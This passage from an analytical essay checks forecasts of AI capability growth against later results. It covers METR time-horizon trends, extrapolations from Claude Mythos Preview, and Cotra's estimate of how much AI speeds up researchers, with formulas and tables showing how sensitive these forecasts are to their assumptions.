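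Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. That makes the faster curve plausible but doesn't establish it. When Epoch AI compared eight curves on past data, several accelerating ones forecast about equally well.

### How dated forecasts have fared

Forecasts that extended the long-run trend have mostly been too low. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would have grown from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 12 hours in November 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, nine months early, and by November press reports put the best models at about a working week.

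The explainer for policymakers, published after Opus 4.6 came out, projected that if the trend continued, models would be able to do a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time starting from 12-hour tasks only if a week means 168 hours. METR counts working time, and with a 40-hour week the same trend reaches week-long tasks in early 2027, more than a year sooner.

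By March, Cotra thought the January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was much too low, and guessed over 100 hours for tasks like METR's. The November reports of about 40 hours fall between these two figures, although they come from a new set of tasks.

Early judgments about the shape of the curve haven't held up well either. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, used a faster-than-exponential curve for the time horizon. After METR tested GPT-5 that August, the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave the results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. One person replied that the 80% figure was strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year.

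Fifteen months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both judgments could be right, because they concern different quantities. Lifland and colleagues, whose group produced *AI 2027*, were also surprised by the speedup. In August 2026, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They think METR's findings at Anthropic imply a speedup of at least that size.

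Forecasts for later years can't be scored yet. Ho and colleagues extended their line to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and converted this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. An error of only 0.1 units in capability changes the horizon by 45%.

### From Mythos Preview to five-year tasks

Extrapolating from a very recent jump has led to the opposite error. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, with an AECI score about 8 points higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online article, explored what would happen if that pace continued. It converted the jump into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 for Mythos Preview. It then assumed one doubling a month for seven months, which gave 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The article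 calls this scenario unlikely and all the numbers extremely uncertain.

The starting horizon could easily have been half as long. The 2.86 doublings correspond to 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. But the 8 points the article read off Anthropic's graph correspond to only about six months of progress, or two doublings, which gives a horizon of 49 hours. Using the 4.5 points per doubling in Ho and colleagues' formula gives about 42 hours. METR's own tests gave at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

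The doubling time was even less certain. Anthropic calculated the speed-up in two ways. If the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The article used a factor roughly in the middle, which shortened the doubling time from three months to one. Applying Anthropic's two factors instead gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.6 months.

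| Horizon of Mythos Preview | Doubling time | Horizon seven months later, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 87 hours | 0.7 months | 43 years |
| 87 hours | 1 month | 5.4 years |
| 87 hours | 1.6 months | 45 weeks |
| 42 hours | 1.6 months | 22 weeks |
| 16 hours | 3 months | 2 weeks |

These forecasts all start from the same two models, but they range from two weeks to 43 years. The last row, which assumes no speed-up, is the closest to the November reports. An early warning came nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, when Claude Opus 4.7 came out and was back on the old trend.

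### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra starts from METR's finding of a doubled pace and estimates that AI may be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than hiring ten times as many people.

The steps can be written as two formulas. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of the old progress and growth in compute is unchanged, then raising the overall pace to *m* times the old one requires algorithms to improve

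*a* = 1 + (*m* − 1)/*s*

times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the labour speed-up needed is *a*². With *m* = 2 and *s* between 0.5 and 1, this gives Cotra's range of four to nine.

But the measurement of the doubled pace is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. With *m* = 1.4, algorithms need to improve only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, and the labour speed-up falls to between two and a little over three. The table uses *s* = 0.6 and covers the range of paces that wouldn't surprise METR.

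| Overall pace | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 19 |

Squaring magnifies any error in the pace. Increasing the pace by 43%, from 1.4 to 2, makes the required labour speed-up two and a half times as large. The required speed-ups fall further if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates. A pace of 1.4 would then include an AI contribution of 1.32, which requires a labour speed-up of about 2.4.

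In the last step, Cotra goes from a range of four to nine up to about ten, to allow for ideas getting harder to find after months of faster progress. That adjustment would be smaller at a lower pace, because researchers would have used up fewer of the easy ideas. Even if it were proportionally as large, it would raise 2.8 only to about four.

A labour speed-up of two to four is consistent with Kwa's best guess of 2.5 for individual researchers, but informal staff polls gave a much higher factor of about twelve. By Cotra's formula, a factor of twelve would raise the overall pace to about 2.5, which is above METR's central estimate but within the range it considers plausible. Kwa's guess is based on code from the spring, and AI's help may have grown since then.

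The link between labour and progress is also disputed. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. By Cotra's formula, this would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast, while the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.75 times. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times what it saw. So even if everyone agreed that the pace had doubled, the implied speed-up of labour could be 7 times or 40 times.

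Cotra then argues that faster research will produce better models, which will speed up research again, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Uncertainty in the starting pace grows with each round of this feedback, and grows again in the conversion to hours. At the old rate of 0.55 units a year, the time horizon rises 7.6-fold annually. At 1.4 times that rate it rises 17-fold, and at twice that rate it rises 58-fold.
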